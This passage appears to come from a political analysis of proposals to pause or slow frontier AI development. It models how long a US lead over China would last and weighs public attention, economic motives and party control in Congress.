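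Suppose, for illustration, that American laboratories are eight months ahead and halve their speed. If Chinese laboratories continue at full speed, they gain half a month of progress every month and catch up after 16 months. If export controls and better security cut Chinese speed by a quarter, catching up takes 32 months. With a complete halt in America, the lead would last only eight months, or just under 11 with those measures, so Slotkin's pause would have to be much shorter than Amodei's slowdown to carry the same strategic risk.

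### Attention, cost and party

The incidents drew more attention from officials than from voters. In Gallup's September survey, hardly anyone named AI as the country's main problem. In Congress, the autumn brought an investigation, a safety board bill and talks between the parties on catastrophic risk, though most of this came after the resignation and the essay. It is hard to say how much the break-in contributed by itself. Without it, Coxon and Amodei would have had a weaker case and perhaps a smaller audience, but for two months the companies and their staff reacted to it much more than the government did.

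The economic explanation fits the responses better. Officials agreed to a two-week ban on two models and a voluntary accord, which cost the economy almost nothing, while every measure that would have stopped frontier training failed or has yet to reach a vote. However, the industry was divided, and Trump could please Nvidia by refusing the laboratories. Officials also talked mostly about losing to China and much less about growth or jobs.

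Party affiliation explains support for regulation better than it explains support for a pause. Democrats pressed for binding rules and Republican leaders resisted them, although Hawley, a Republican, wanted mandatory testing. Most of the Democrats' proposals would have let training continue. As the leader of a Labour government, Burnham did not share the Republicans' dislike of regulation, but he did not propose a halt either.

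Party control will matter more from January, when Democrats can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and choose which bills reach a vote. They cannot pass a pause alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). A pause before 2029 therefore needs either many Republicans or Trump's signature. He has already changed course on AI once, in June, over a danger that someone could demonstrate to him.
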